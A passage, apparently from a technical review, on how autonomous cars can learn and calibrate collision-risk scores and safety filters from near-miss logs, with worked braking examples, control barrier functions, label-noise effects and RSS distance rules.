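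The constraint therefore has to depend on what the car can still do. Cao and colleagues' definition of a safe state in racing also works on the road, where a state is safe if the car can still take some sequence of actions that avoids a collision. If the car can only brake, it is already unsafe 42 m from the van, even though nothing looks alarming yet. Near-miss logs record when the driver reacted, which may be well after the last chance to avoid a collision had passed.

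### Working backwards from a collision

Reachability analysis finds the unsafe states in three steps:

1. Mark every state in which the car is in a collision.
2. Go back one time step and mark every state from which all available actions lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat until there are no new states to mark.

If a car travelling at 20 m/s can only brake, working back one second marks all gaps below 17 m, ignoring the delay. Working back two seconds raises this limit to 28 m, and three seconds raises it to 33 m. The limit stops increasing at 33.3 m because the car comes to rest after braking for 3.3 s. The delay adds another 10 m.

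The same procedure can produce a risk score $R$. Let $h(x)$ measure the danger in the present state, with positive values for a collision. Then

$$R(x_t) = \max\big\{\,h(x_t),\ \min_{a} R(x_{t+1})\,\big\}$$

where $a$ is the car's action. The risk is either the present danger or the lowest danger the car can still achieve later, whichever is greater. (Most papers reverse the sign, so that positive values are safe.) If $h$ is the gap to the van with its sign reversed, $R$ is the stopping distance minus the gap. It is −6.7 m when the car is 50 m away and +13.3 m when it is 30 m away. This score has a natural threshold at zero, which the scores learned by comparing drives lack.

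Unlike a broken-down van, other traffic can move unexpectedly. The standard analysis assumes that the other driver does whatever is most likely to cause a collision. Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, point out that under this assumption, driving alongside a car in the next lane counts as unsafe, because that car could swerve at any moment. The calculation also grows very quickly with the number of variables, so they solve it for two vehicles at a time.

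### Limiting how fast the risk may rise

A control barrier function turns the boundary between safe and unsafe states into a rule for each moment. The car may approach the boundary, but it has to do so more slowly as it gets closer. In its simplest form, the rule is

$$\frac{dR}{dt} \le -\kappa R$$

with $\kappa > 0$. While $R$ is negative, the right-hand side is positive and the risk may rise. At $R = 0$ it may not rise any further, so a car that starts on the safe side and always follows the rule stays there.

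Leaving out the delay again, the car 50 m from the van has $R$ = 33.3 − 50 = −16.7 m. With $\kappa$ = 0.5 per second, the risk may rise by at most 8.3 m per second:

| Action | Rise in risk per second | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the speed | 20.0 m | No |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 13.3 m | No |
| Brake at 3.5 m/s² | 8.3 m | Yes, just |
| Brake at 6 m/s² | 0 m | Yes |

A safety filter built on this rule makes the smallest change that satisfies it. In Tabbara and Sibai (2025), *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, the filter solves

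$$\min_{a}\ \lVert a - a_{\text{planner}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dR}{dt} \le -\kappa R.$$

If the planner commands 2 m/s² of braking, the filter raises it to 3.5 m/s², but it leaves a command of 5 m/s² unchanged. With a larger $\kappa$, the filter intervenes later and brakes harder. With $\kappa$ = 1, it would leave the 2 m/s² command unchanged at this distance.

The rule works only if the car can always carry it out. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) warn in *V-OCBF* that control limits can leave a filter with no solution. If a wet road limits braking to 3 m/s², the car in the table cannot reach the required 3.5 m/s². The score was also wrong, because the car needs 66.7 m to stop at 3 m/s² and has only 50 m.

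### Learning the boundary from recorded driving

Engineers can calculate $R$ exactly for a van on a straight road. In traffic, it depends on what other people are likely to do. Leung and colleagues learn this from recordings of cars weaving through motorway traffic. They assume that reasonable drivers don't put themselves in situations they can't get out of. They estimate from collision-free driving how quickly drivers let the danger grow, a rate that corresponds to $\kappa$ above. Negative examples can sharpen the boundary, but the method doesn't need them.

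Leung and colleagues then repeated the worst-case analysis with one restriction, that the other driver must leave the car at least one action that satisfies the learned rule. With a horizon of two seconds, the standard analysis marked 10.9% of the states they examined as unsafe, compared with 9.8% for the restricted one. The reduction is modest, but the unsafe region also became narrower, so fewer cars in adjacent lanes counted as threats. In recorded traffic from a Los Angeles motorway, which contained no collisions, both versions still marked some moments as unsafe, though fewer than 5%.

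A two-second horizon is short for a hard constraint. In the van example, it would mark only gaps below 28 m as unsafe, but the braking distance is 33 m. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that the assurance also no longer holds if another driver breaks the learned rule, and they suggest adding a detector for unusual events.

Tayal and colleagues use the backward recursion to learn the risk score from logged drives. The recursion depends on the best available action, but a log shows only the action the driver took. If a distracted driver 50 m from the van doesn't brake and hits it, using only the recorded action would mark the state at 50 m as unsafe, even though braking would have prevented the crash. Their method, V-OCBF, therefore gives more weight to the best outcomes in the data, without estimating what would happen after actions that nobody took.

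This should make the score less cautious than copying the average driver would. But as with Cao and colleagues' safe laps, a good outcome on public roads may only mean that somebody else made room.

The recursion also has a useless solution, in which every state gets the same very high risk. To rule this out, Tayal and colleagues mix some of the present danger into each training target:

$$(1-\gamma)\,h(x_t) + \gamma \max\big\{\,h(x_t),\ \min_{a} R(x_{t+1})\,\big\}$$

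with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. They prove that following the recursion keeps the system safe from one step to the next, but only if the learned score contains no errors. The filter also needs a model of how the vehicle moves when it runs, although training doesn't.

Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, come closest to learning from near-miss records. They label the moment of collision "unsafe" and leave the nine time steps before it unlabelled, since the robot could still have avoided the collision in some of them. During training, a second network searches for the safest action in each unlabelled state. If this action leads to a state that the model classifies as both safe and similar to the training data, the earlier state is labelled "safe"; otherwise, it is labelled "unsafe". The "unsafe" label gradually extends back from the collision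 to the last moment when the robot could have avoided it.

For a test with pedestrians, Yu and colleagues drove a robot by hand for 40 minutes, deliberately including about 25 minutes of failed runs. The trained robot completed 93.3% of 30 runs without failure, compared with 46.7% for a standard learned barrier function and 86.7% for the best conventional navigation system, a difference of only two runs from the latter. The robot moved at no more than 0.22 m/s and could stop within 3 cm when braking at 1 m/s², so the test hardly involved the stopping-distance problem. All the failures came from pedestrian movements that didn't resemble the training data.

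### When the planner searches for a low score

A miss rate of 5% applies to a dangerous manoeuvre drawn in the same way as the calibration cases. A planner doesn't draw manoeuvres that way, because it generates many and keeps those that pass. If 20 dangerous candidates each have an independent 5% chance of scoring below the threshold, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%.$$

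The car may still choose a safe candidate, but the planner ranks the remaining candidates by progress and comfort, and dangerous manoeuvres often score well on progress because they don't slow the car. The 64% figure also assumes that candidates pass or fail independently. If all 20 are slight variations on one swerve, they will probably pass or fail together, and the probability stays closer to 5%.

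A planner that searches continuously for the fastest path below the threshold can do worse than one that chooses among 20 fixed candidates. Suppose the score underestimates the risk of passing very close to parked vehicles at speed, because the log contains few such conflicts. The search will tend to find those paths, since they are fast and score below the threshold. Testing the score on random samples could easily miss this error.

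Engineers can solve this by calibrating on every candidate the planner proposes. For each calibration scene, they run the planner, identify the dangerous candidates and keep the lowest score among them. In the van example, holding the speed scored 0.95 and braking gently 0.80, so they would keep 0.80. If a motorcyclist is alongside, the lane change is dangerous too, and they would keep its score of 0.40 instead. If they use 19 scenes and set the threshold at the lowest score they kept, the system lets a dangerous candidate through in at most one new scene in 20 on average, however many candidates there are.

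This calibration needs outcomes for manoeuvres that nobody drove, so it depends on a simulator. Engineers also have to repeat it whenever the planner starts proposing different candidates. A simpler option is to reduce the permitted miss rate for each candidate from 5% to 5%/20 = 0.25%. This also covers correlated misses, but even the average guarantee then needs 399 near-misses instead of 19.

### How the filter changes the data

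Even a correctly calibrated filter changes which situations the car encounters. A car that often stops behind parked vans will have traffic closing in from behind more often than the logged human drivers did. The usual remedy, as Tabbara and Sibai describe it, is to run the filter, label the new drives, retrain and repeat until the training data match the situations the filter produces. Collecting those drives is expensive, and they may be dangerous because an unfinished filter is in control.

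Luo and colleagues consider recalibration after such a change practical, since about 50 unsafe cases were enough in most of their experiments. That may be true of their automatically labelled cases, but at the 100-Car study's rate of about one near-crash per 2,600 miles, collecting 50 would take about 130,000 miles of driving. The new threshold would then change the car's driving again.

Another option is to make the score pessimistic about unfamiliar states. Tabbara and Sibai start from safe recorded states, predict where random actions would lead, and train the model to give those states a higher risk. In one test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal using overhead images. With the same imitation-trained controller, the results over 50 runs were:

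| Filter | Runs with a collision | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 98% |
| Ordinary learned barrier function | 6% | 68% |
| Pessimistic version | 0% | 86% |

The pessimistic filter was both safer and less obstructive than the ordinary one. But zero collisions in 50 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate of almost 6%, and Tabbara and Sibai offer no formal guarantee. A filter can also make a system less safe than it would be without one. In another test, with a swimming robot, the ordinary filter increased the average cost from 1.49 to 2.34 across five controllers, while the pessimistic one reduced it to 0.59. Tabbara and Sibai suggest that the ordinary filter may have failed because it took the robot into states unlike those in its training data.

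Yu and colleagues' system removes every candidate action that leads to an unsafe or unfamiliar state, then chooses the remaining one that makes the most progress. Having fewer candidates also makes the system less likely to accept a dangerous one by mistake. However, emergency braking and swerving are rare in ordinary driving, so a strict familiarity test could remove the manoeuvres the car needs most. It seems sensible to keep full braking among the candidates however rarely it occurs in the data.

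### Seven interventions an hour

These remedies all tend to make the filter stricter, which produces more false alarms. Even a 1% false alarm rate would be hard to tolerate. If the system makes one decision every five seconds, an hour of safe driving contains 720 decisions and about seven unnecessary interventions.

To reduce false alarms to one in 100 hours, the false-alarm rate would have to be 1 in 72,000 windows, or about 0.0014%. Engineers can at least test this rate with ordinary driving data, which is plentiful. If the windows are independent, about 300 hours without a false alarm would demonstrate the target with 95% confidence.

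An unnecessary intervention can also endanger the traffic behind, as when the Grab vehicle in Singapore braked for a green light. If a filter triggered seven such events an hour, it could easily cause more conflicts than it prevented. Slowing slightly would be less disruptive than a sudden stop but would help less in a real emergency.

### When every manoeuvre is forbidden

Sometimes the filter rejects every candidate, and the procedure in Yu and colleagues' paper then returns a "no safe control" error. A robot moving at walking pace or slower can simply stop, but a car at 20 m/s is still moving and needs a control input.

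The rejection may be correct or a false alarm, and the car often can't tell which. It is correct at 30 m from the van with no room to swerve, because every option ends in a collision. A hard constraint then offers no way to choose between the options, even though full braking is much better than not braking. It reduces the impact speed from 20 m/s to 12.6 m/s, which removes 60% of the kinetic energy. A false alarm can happen when fog makes the whole scene look unfamiliar.

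The car therefore needs a fallback manoeuvre prepared in advance, such as braking to a stop in its lane. Cao and colleagues describe a predictive safety filter that provides one. At each step, the filter searches for a sequence of actions that breaks no constraint, ends in a safe state and has a first action as close as possible to the planner's proposal. The car carries out that first action, and the filter searches again. If a search fails, the car can continue with the rest of the previous sequence, provided other road users have behaved as predicted.

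In the van example, suppose the filter checks every 0.1 s, during which the car travels 2 m:

1. At 50 m, holding the speed would leave 48 m. The car needs 43.3 m to stop, so the filter allows it.
2. At 48 m and 46 m, the same check leaves 46 m and 44 m, and the filter allows the car to continue.
3. At 44 m, holding the speed would leave 42 m, which is too short. The filter orders firm braking, and the car stops 0.7 m from the van.

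The filter checks only that the car can still stop after the next action, so it does not need to assess whether the scene looks dangerous. A learned risk score can still be used to reject candidate actions, but it should not be used to reject the fallback, because the car could again be left with no instruction.

Stopping isn't always safe either. A car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a railway crossing may be hit by a train, so fallbacks have to vary with location. The 0.7 m margin also disappears if the road is slightly slippery, so a practical system would assume weaker braking and leave more room.

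### Hand-written distance rules

If the fallback depends mainly on stopping distance, engineers can write much of the constraint by hand. The best-known example is responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. For two vehicles travelling in the same direction, the minimum gap is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}$$

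Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and $\rho$ is the rear vehicle's response time. During that time, the rear vehicle might accelerate at up to $a$, and afterwards it brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The front vehicle might brake at up to $b_{\max}$. The first three terms are the rear vehicle's stopping distance, and the last is the front vehicle's.

For the van, $v_f$ = 0. With $\rho$ = 0.5 s, $b_{\min}$ = 6 m/s² and $a$ = 2 m/s², the minimum gap is 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 = 47 m, slightly more than the earlier 43.3 m because the car might be accelerating when the danger appears. The car must brake when the gap falls below this minimum, so the rule defines both the dangerous situation and the required response.

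RSS can also forbid behavior that is common and rarely leads to a near-miss, which neither kind of learned score could do. Suppose both vehicles travel at 20 m/s and the one in front can brake at 8 m/s². The front vehicle can then stop in 25 m, while RSS assumes the rear one may need 47 m, so the minimum gap is 22 m, or 1.1 s. Following at a distance of 12 m, or 0.6 s, breaks the rule even if drivers do it often and near-misses are rare.

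However, the result depends on numbers that someone has to choose. If the road is wet and $b_{\min}$ is only 3 m/s², the minimum gap to the van rises from 47 m to 84 m. A car that always kept the wet-road gap would brake far too early on a dry road, but the dry-road gap is too short to avoid hitting the van in the wet. RSS also has rules for right of way and limited visibility, but these too need assumptions about what other people might do, and a distance formula doesn't account for whether the driver ahead is looking at a phone.

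Leung and colleagues tested a simpler rule, inspired by RSS and a similar system, in which both vehicles brake as hard as possible and neither steers. It was the most optimistic of the four methods they compared, and it marked no moment in the Los Angeles data as unsafe. Since the data contain no collisions, this could mean either a low false-alarm rate or a high miss rate. Leung and colleagues worry about a high miss rate because a car that overestimates its safety may drive too confidently.

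### A threshold that triggers a shield

Some designs use the score to decide when a separate safety controller should step in. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe one called RAIL, which is also meant to protect cars against hacked controls and faked sensor readings. Its risk score combines three signals, each between 0 and 1: how far the steering departs from the plan, how short the TTC is, and how unusual the readings from the laser scanner are. The formula is

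$$\text{risk} = 1 - (1 - 0.3\,r_{\text{steering}})(1 - 0.4\,r_{\text{TTC}})(1 - 0.3\,r_{\text{scanner}}).$$

If the signals are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, the risk is 1 − 0.97 × 0.64 × 0.97 = 0.40. RAIL selects a "shield", such as extra braking or a speed cap, when the risk exceeds a threshold of 0.3. With these weights, the steering or scanner signal alone can only raise the risk to 0.3, so it needs a small contribution from another signal to exceed the threshold, although Wasif and colleagues intend a single strong signal to be enough.

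RAIL doesn't simply replace the planner's action. It blends the two:

$$\text{executed action} = (1-\alpha)\times\text{planner's action} + \alpha\times\text{shield's action}$$

where $\alpha$ increases with the risk. This avoids abrupt interventions, so false alarms do less harm. In a real emergency, though, a compromise can fail where the shield would have worked. If the planner holds the speed 50 m from the van and the shield brakes at 5 m/s², the shield alone would stop the car in 40 m, leaving out the delay. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, the car brakes at 2.5 m/s² and, if nothing changes, hits the van at 12.2 m/s. Blending can be worse still for steering, because halfway between passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right is the obstacle itself.

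In simulation, RAIL reached its destination in 85% of test drives and averaged 0.75 collisions or road departures per drive. The best earlier method also reached its destination in 85% of drives and averaged 0.76, while a human expert averaged 0.03. RAIL's advantage was clearer when Wasif and colleagues tampered with the controls. It completed 68% of drives, compared with 62% for the best alternative, and a human had to take over in 37% rather than 74%.

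Further tests of RAIL show that intervening too often makes driving worse. When Wasif and colleagues removed a training penalty that discouraged use of the shield, violations fell slightly, from 0.75 to 0.72 per drive, but the success rate dropped from 85% to 74% and the average speed fell from 22.8 to 16.6 km/h. Much of RAIL's protection comes from the TTC signal, a hand-written measure that is over 50 years old. It was the most important of the three signals. Without it, the success rate was 67% and violations rose to 1.02 per drive.

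A layered system can still be a good design if the distance rule and its fallback override the learned score. The score should only be able to make the car more cautious, for example by lowering its speed near a pedestrian who may step out. The distance rule then still applies when the score misses a hazard. However, false alarms from the two layers add up, and both layers depend on the same sensors. If the cameras and laser scanner don't detect the van, the distance rule can't measure the gap to it.

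## What do wrong and missing labels do to the score and the threshold?

The guarantees for a calibrated threshold assume that every case in the calibration set was dangerous and that the set is a fair sample of the dangers on the road. Near-miss logs usually violate both assumptions because they include harmless events labeled "dangerous" and omit dangerous events that nobody noticed. Harmless events in the calibration set mostly cause false alarms. Missing dangers are worse because they make the system look safer than it is.

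### Where the errors come from

Many false entries start with a trigger. Sudweeks (2015), in *Using Functional Classification to Enhance Naturalistic Driving Data Crash/Near Crash Algorithms*, counted how often each trigger in the 100-Car study fired and how often a reviewer then confirmed an event on the video:

| Trigger | Confirmed | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking or acceleration | 3,675 | 7,937 | 68% |
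| Short time to collision ahead | 5,371 | 25,536 | 83% |
| Strong sideways acceleration | 88 | 3,269 | 97% |
| Quick swerve | 1,651 | 84,648 | 98% |
| All 11 kinds in his count | 11,518 | 132,272 | 92% |

One car produced about 65,000 of the swerve triggers, probably because of a hardware or data fault. Without that car, about 92% of the swerve triggers would still have been false. The trigger was still needed, though, because 17% of the confirmed events set off no other trigger.

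Of the 9,123 confirmed events in Sudweeks' count, only 828 (9%) were crashes or near-crashes, and the rest were milder. If a fleet skipped the video review and trained on raw triggers, only about one in a hundred log entries would be a near-miss.

*A Method for Vehicle Collision Risk Assessment through Inferring Driver's Braking Actions* (2020) reports 3,374 near-crashes and one crash from a 30-day driving test, compared with 11 near-crashes per crash in the 100-Car study. Many of the 3,374 were probably ordinary hard braking, and the paper says video review is necessary. Definitions also vary between studies. *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* lists one study that requires braking of only 1.5 m/s², together with some sideways acceleration, and another that accepts braking of 0.4 m/s², which may be a misprint for 0.4 g. The gentle braking in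 the van example, at 2 m/s², exceeds both thresholds as printed.

Reviewers make mistakes too. *Potentially Critical Driving Situations During "Blue-light" Driving* describes a test in which three people independently watched 62 minutes of video from emergency vehicles. All three marked 54% of the critical situations, and two of them marked another 20%. If one person marked each of the rest, a single reviewer found 76% of them on average. Some of this disagreement was only about where one situation ended and the next began. When all three had marked a situation, they agreed fairly well on its type, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.785 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Sudweeks expects reviewers to become less watchful when very few of the clips contain an event.

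Automatic evaluators can produce crude labels. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their zero-EPDMS rule gives the same label to violations of different kinds and severities. A car that puts a wheel over the edge of the drivable area and one that hits a pedestrian may both count as failures.

### Takeovers hide what would have happened

When a safety driver takes over, the log doesn't show what the system would have done. The filter described earlier lets the car hold its speed until it is 44 m from the van, then brakes so that the car stops 0.7 m short. If a nervous safety driver takes over at 46 m, the log shows a takeover followed by a safe stop. Labelling the system's behaviour "undesirable" would be wrong here, but the log would look much the same if the system had never detected the van.

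Engineers can often find out by replaying the recorded sensor data through the driving software. This works for the van, which stays where it is, but less well for a pedestrian, who might have stepped back if the car had kept going. Some outcomes therefore remain unknown.

Leaving out undecided cases can hide a high miss rate, the share of dangerous cases that score below the threshold. Suppose replays of 100 takeovers show that 30 would have ended in a collision and 50 would not, while 20 remain undecided. One of the 30 dangerous cases and four of the 20 undecided ones score below the threshold. If engineers discard the undecided cases, the miss rate is 1/30, or 3.3%. If all 20 were dangerous, it is 5/50, or 10%. It is highest if only the four low-scoring undecided cases were dangerous, at 5/34, or 14.7%.

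### Dangers that no trigger caught

Sudweeks' data also show how much a log depends on the choice of triggers. A third of the confirmed events set off only the trigger for a short time to collision ahead. A fleet that searched only for hard braking or acceleration would have found about 40% of the events, and its log would have contained no sign of the other 60%. (Most of these events were mild, so the shares for near-crashes may differ.)

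These figures don't include events that set off no trigger at all, such as the earlier near-miss in which the driver never looks up.

### How wrong labels change the score

Random label errors do less damage than systematic ones. Suppose that 20% of the log is harmless, and that these harmless events are a random sample of ordinary driving. A classifier trained on this log and unlabelled driving then learns a density ratio of

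$$0.8 \times \text{true ratio} + 0.2.$$

A true ratio of 80 becomes 64.2, and a true ratio of 0 becomes 0.2. The numbers are wrong but the ranking doesn't change.

But false triggers are not a random sample of driving. Suppose the harmless 20% are all firm, controlled stops, which make up 0.1% of ordinary driving. Their ratio is 20%/0.1% = 200, while the situation with a true ratio of 80 now gets about 64. A controlled stop then scores about three times as high as a real hazard, and a veto based on this score could prevent the car from braking for the van. Engineers might notice this error, because no ratio can exceed 100 if 1% of all situations are dangerous.

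To test how random labelling errors affect OSIL, Burnwal and colleagues replaced 10%, 20% or 50% of the undesirable runs in the simulated circling task with runs from the unlabelled set. OSIL's performance fell as the share of wrong labels rose, but at 20% (ten runs out of 50) it still did better than all the methods they compared it with.

The costs of the runs may explain why the decline was gradual. The undesirable runs had an average cost of 248, which is 118 more than the average of 130 for the unlabelled ones. If the replacements were typical unlabelled runs, the difference shrinks to 94 at 20% and to 59 at 50%. The comparisons that OSIL learns from therefore still favour the right answer on average, but less strongly. The test provides little evidence about false triggers, because the wrong runs didn't all share one conspicuous harmless habit such as firm braking.

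A different loss can make training less sensitive to wrong labels. The usual penalty for a case labelled "dangerous" is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the model's predicted probability of danger. Suppose a harmless stop is mislabelled "dangerous" and the model correctly predicts $q = 0.01$. The penalty is 4.6, and it falls 100 times as steeply with $q$ as the simpler penalty $1-q$. The wrong label therefore has a large effect on training.

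With the simpler loss, the penalty is $1-q$ for the label "dangerous" and $q$ for the label "safe", so the two always add up to 1. If $\ell$ is the penalty under the correct label and a random share $\eta$ of all labels is wrong, the expected penalty is

$$(1-\eta)\,\ell + \eta\,(1-\ell) = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,\ell.$$

As long as $\eta$ is below one half, the model that minimises this also minimises the penalty under the correct labels. But this holds only if errors are equally common in both classes, which is far from true of near-miss logs. The simpler loss also gives little weight to genuine dangers that look unusual. If a motorcyclist is alongside in a rare kind of scene and the model predicts a probability of 0.01, training treats the case like a labelling mistake.

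Relabelling uses a trained model to find suspicious labels. Suppose a log of 1,000 events labelled as near-misses contains 200 harmless ones, and 90% of the harmless events but only 5% of the genuine near-misses score below some value. Then 180 harmless events and 40 genuine near-misses fall below it. A reviewer who watches these 220 clips will find 180 of the 200 wrong labels by watching 22% of the log. If engineers delete the 220 clips without watching them, they also lose the 40 genuine near-misses that the model is worst at recognising.

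Sudweeks' results from real driving show how large this loss can be. He trained a classifier to separate real swerves from false triggers by the shape of the car's turning motion. It removed 42% of the false triggers, but also 19% of the near-crashes. That could save reviewers a lot of time in a very large study, but the loss is serious when near-crashes are scarce.

Automatic deletion does even more harm in the calibration set. If a filter removes the lowest-scoring 5% of real near-misses, and engineers then set a threshold that misses 5% of the rest, the true miss rate is 5% + 0.95 × 5% = 9.75%.

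### Harmless events in the calibration set

Suppose a calibration set has 100 cases, of which 20 are harmless, and engineers set the threshold so that five cases score below it. At most five of the harmless cases can be below the threshold, so at least 15 of the 20, or 75%, are above it and would set off an alarm. If $\alpha$ is the target miss rate and $h$ the harmless share of the calibration set, then

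$$\text{alarms on such harmless events} \ge 1-\frac{\alpha}{h}, \qquad \text{true miss rate} \le \frac{\alpha}{1-h}.$$

For a 5% target, this gives:

| Harmless share of the calibration set | Harmless events that set off an alarm | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No minimum | At most 5.3% |
| 10% | At least 50% | At most 5.6% |
| 20% | At least 75% | At most 6.25% |
| 50% | At least 90% | At most 10% |

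If the harmless cases all score lower than the genuine near-misses, the five cases below the threshold are all harmless. The system is then safe, because it misses no genuine near-misses, but obstructive, because it sets off alarms for harmless events. A stricter target makes it more obstructive. At 1%, if harmless cases still make up 20%, at least 95% of such harmless events set off an alarm.

These limits assume that the calibration set is large enough that chance variation is negligible and that its genuine near-misses represent the dangers on the road. The alarm figures apply only to harmless events like those in the set, such as firm but controlled stops. Ordinary cruising may score much lower and set off few alarms.

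### Dangerous events missing from the calibration set

Now suppose that every label in the log is right, but 20% of dangerous situations never enter it. The threshold misses 5% of the dangers that the log does cover and half of the others. The true miss rate is

$$0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 14\%.$$

A test on held-out near-misses will still show 5%, because they come from the same log. Collecting 15,000 near-misses instead of 59 would make engineers more confident in the 5% figure without correcting it.

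This calculation assumes that the calibration set is a fair sample of the dangers that the triggers can catch. The 20% and 50% are invented, and the real values cannot be estimated from the log. The true miss rate would be 4% if the score flagged all the unlogged dangers and 24% if it flagged none. A high rate is plausible if the score was trained on the same log, where these dangers appear only as unlabelled driving.

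A stricter target may not help much. Even if the system caught every danger of the logged kinds, it would still miss 10% of all dangers unless the lower threshold also caught more of the unlogged kinds.

The two kinds of error can also mask each other's effects. Suppose harmless events have pushed the threshold so low that the system misses none of the logged dangers and only 25% of the unlogged ones. The true miss rate is then 0.2 × 25% = 5%, as intended. If engineers remove the harmless events and recalibrate, the threshold rises and the miss rate could return to 14%. Engineers should still remove these events to get rid of false alarms, but they should look for missing dangers before raising the threshold.

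### When is label noise harmless?

In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) are more optimistic about wrong labels. They study the standard form of conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels for each case and guarantees that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

One experiment used 10,000 photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. Calibration used one person's labels, which differed from the majority label in about 5% of photographs. The resulting prediction sets contained the majority label about 93% of the time, more than the required 90%. Wrong labels made the model look less accurate than it was, so calibration produced larger, more cautious sets. Harmless events in a near-miss log make a threshold more cautious in much the same way.

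Einbinder and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds under several kinds of random noise, given some conditions on the model, and conclude that most users don't need to correct for noise. However, one of their tests shows why this conclusion doesn't cover near-miss logs. In artificial data with ten classes, they made 5% of the labels wrong. Random errors raised the share of correct sets to about 94% for an ideal model, but the share fell when the errors turned the rarest classes into the most common one. Einbinder and colleagues give an example from medicine, where people may label a rare abnormal case as normal. A dangerous situation that no trigger catches is the same kind of error, because it ends up in the ordinary driving data.

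Events missing at random do no harm. If a storage fault deleted a random fifth of all near-misses, the rest would still be a fair sample and the guarantee would still hold. Missing events do harm when the triggers and the score tend to fail to detect the same dangers.

There is also a general correction, which Einbinder and colleagues take from earlier work. It uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If noise changes the distribution by at most $\delta$, engineers can calibrate to a target that is stricter by about $\delta$. (The printed formula loosens the target instead, apparently because of a misprint.)

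In the two examples above, $\delta$ can be as high as 20%, so no threshold could guarantee a 5% miss rate. A threshold calibrated to 5% would guarantee only a miss rate of at most 25%. This bound is far too pessimistic for the set with harmless events, where the true limit is 6.25%, but about right for the log with missing dangers, where the miss rate can reach 24%. Einbinder and colleagues doubt that the correction is very useful, because the distance is hard to estimate.

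Later methods try to correct for label noise. *A Conformal Prediction Score that is Robust to Label Noise* (Penso and Goldberger, 2024) uses the noise level to estimate what the calibration scores would have been with correct labels. On medical images, its prediction sets were much smaller than those of other methods and still met the coverage guarantee. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies a similar correction to thresholds that update as new data arrive. Its guarantee requires noise that is uniform across classes and has a known rate, and near-miss logs meet neither condition.

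Engineers could still use the same idea to correct for harmless events. If they know the harmless share $h$ and have a reviewed sample of false triggers, they can compute

$$\text{genuine cases below the threshold} = \frac{\text{all cases below} - h \times \text{harmless cases below}}{1-h},$$

where each quantity is a share of its own group. Suppose $h$ is 20%, and 12% of all the calibration cases and 40% of the harmless ones score below a possible threshold. The miss rate is then (12% − 8%)/0.8 = 5%. This threshold meets the target and sets off alarms on 60% of the harmless events, instead of at least 75%.

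The correction is risky if engineers overestimate $h$. If the true share is only 10%, the same threshold misses (12% − 4%)/0.9 = 8.9% of the genuine cases. The correction also doesn't account for missing dangers, because they don't appear in any of the quantities.

### Checking the labels

The simplest check is to have a second person review a random sample of the calibration set without seeing the first label or the risk score. If 10 of 200 sampled cases are harmless, the harmless share of the whole set is probably between 2% and 9%. In SHRP2, a second person checked every crash and near-crash, which is feasible because there are so few of them.

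Reviewers may also reject genuine near-misses. Engineers can measure this by mixing known near-misses into the clips that reviewers watch. A reviewer who rejects 10 of 50 known near-misses probably also rejects about a fifth of the other genuine ones. When reviewers disagree about a case, it seems safer to keep it in the calibration set, because keeping a harmless case mainly causes false alarms, while removing a genuine one can raise the miss rate.

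Finding unlogged dangers takes a second method of detection that doesn't depend on the driver's reaction, such as Jiao and colleagues' measure of unusually small gaps. Suppose this method finds 80 near-misses that reviewers confirm, and only 60 of them are in the log. The log is then missing about 25% of dangerous situations. If 10 of the 20 unlogged near-misses score below the threshold, the estimated miss rate is

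$$0.75 \times 5\% + 0.25 \times 50\% = 16\%.$$

With only 20 unlogged cases, the 50% could be anything from 27% to 73%. The 25% will be too low if both methods miss the same events. The risk score is also unsuitable as the second method, because it would find only the unlogged dangers that already score highly.

Engineers should then check the miss rate for each type and severity of event. Suppose an evaluator labels 90 cases of leaving the drivable area and 10 collisions as "failure". A threshold that misses five of the 100 cases meets a 5% target, but all five could be collisions, which would be half of the collisions. Separate thresholds prevent this, although 10 collisions are too few to guarantee a 5% miss rate without constant alarms. If the second method finds a type of danger that the log lacks, its cases can start a new group. Until that group is large enough to calibrate, the car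 needs a hand-written rule for that danger.

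## Does a threshold set on a test track hold on public roads?

A threshold set on a test track keeps its miss rate on public roads only if dangerous situations on the road resemble those on the track. They often don't, because engineers design tracks to be safe, tidy and repeatable.

### What a track leaves out

Test tracks have only a few road layouts, usually with clear markings and nothing blocking the view unless engineers put it there. A dummy pedestrian never hesitates or steps back, and the other cars have trained drivers who follow a script. Tests also tend to take place in good weather with clean cameras, which makes sensing easier.

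The people taking part also know that something is about to happen. Suppose a driver who expects an obstacle starts braking after 0.7 s, while one who doesn't takes 1.5 s. Both are travelling at 20 m/s, notice the broken-down van from 50 m and brake at 6 m/s². The first needs 47.3 m and stops just short of the van. The second needs 63.3 m and hits it at 12.6 m/s. (The reaction times are illustrative.)

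The most direct test would be to set a threshold on a track, drive the same car on public roads with that threshold, and compare the miss rates. University of Michigan Engineering reports its 90% improvement only from the Mcity track, and Luo and colleagues used recorded road driving for both calibration and testing. Neither shows how much the miss rate changes between track and road.

### Three kinds of change

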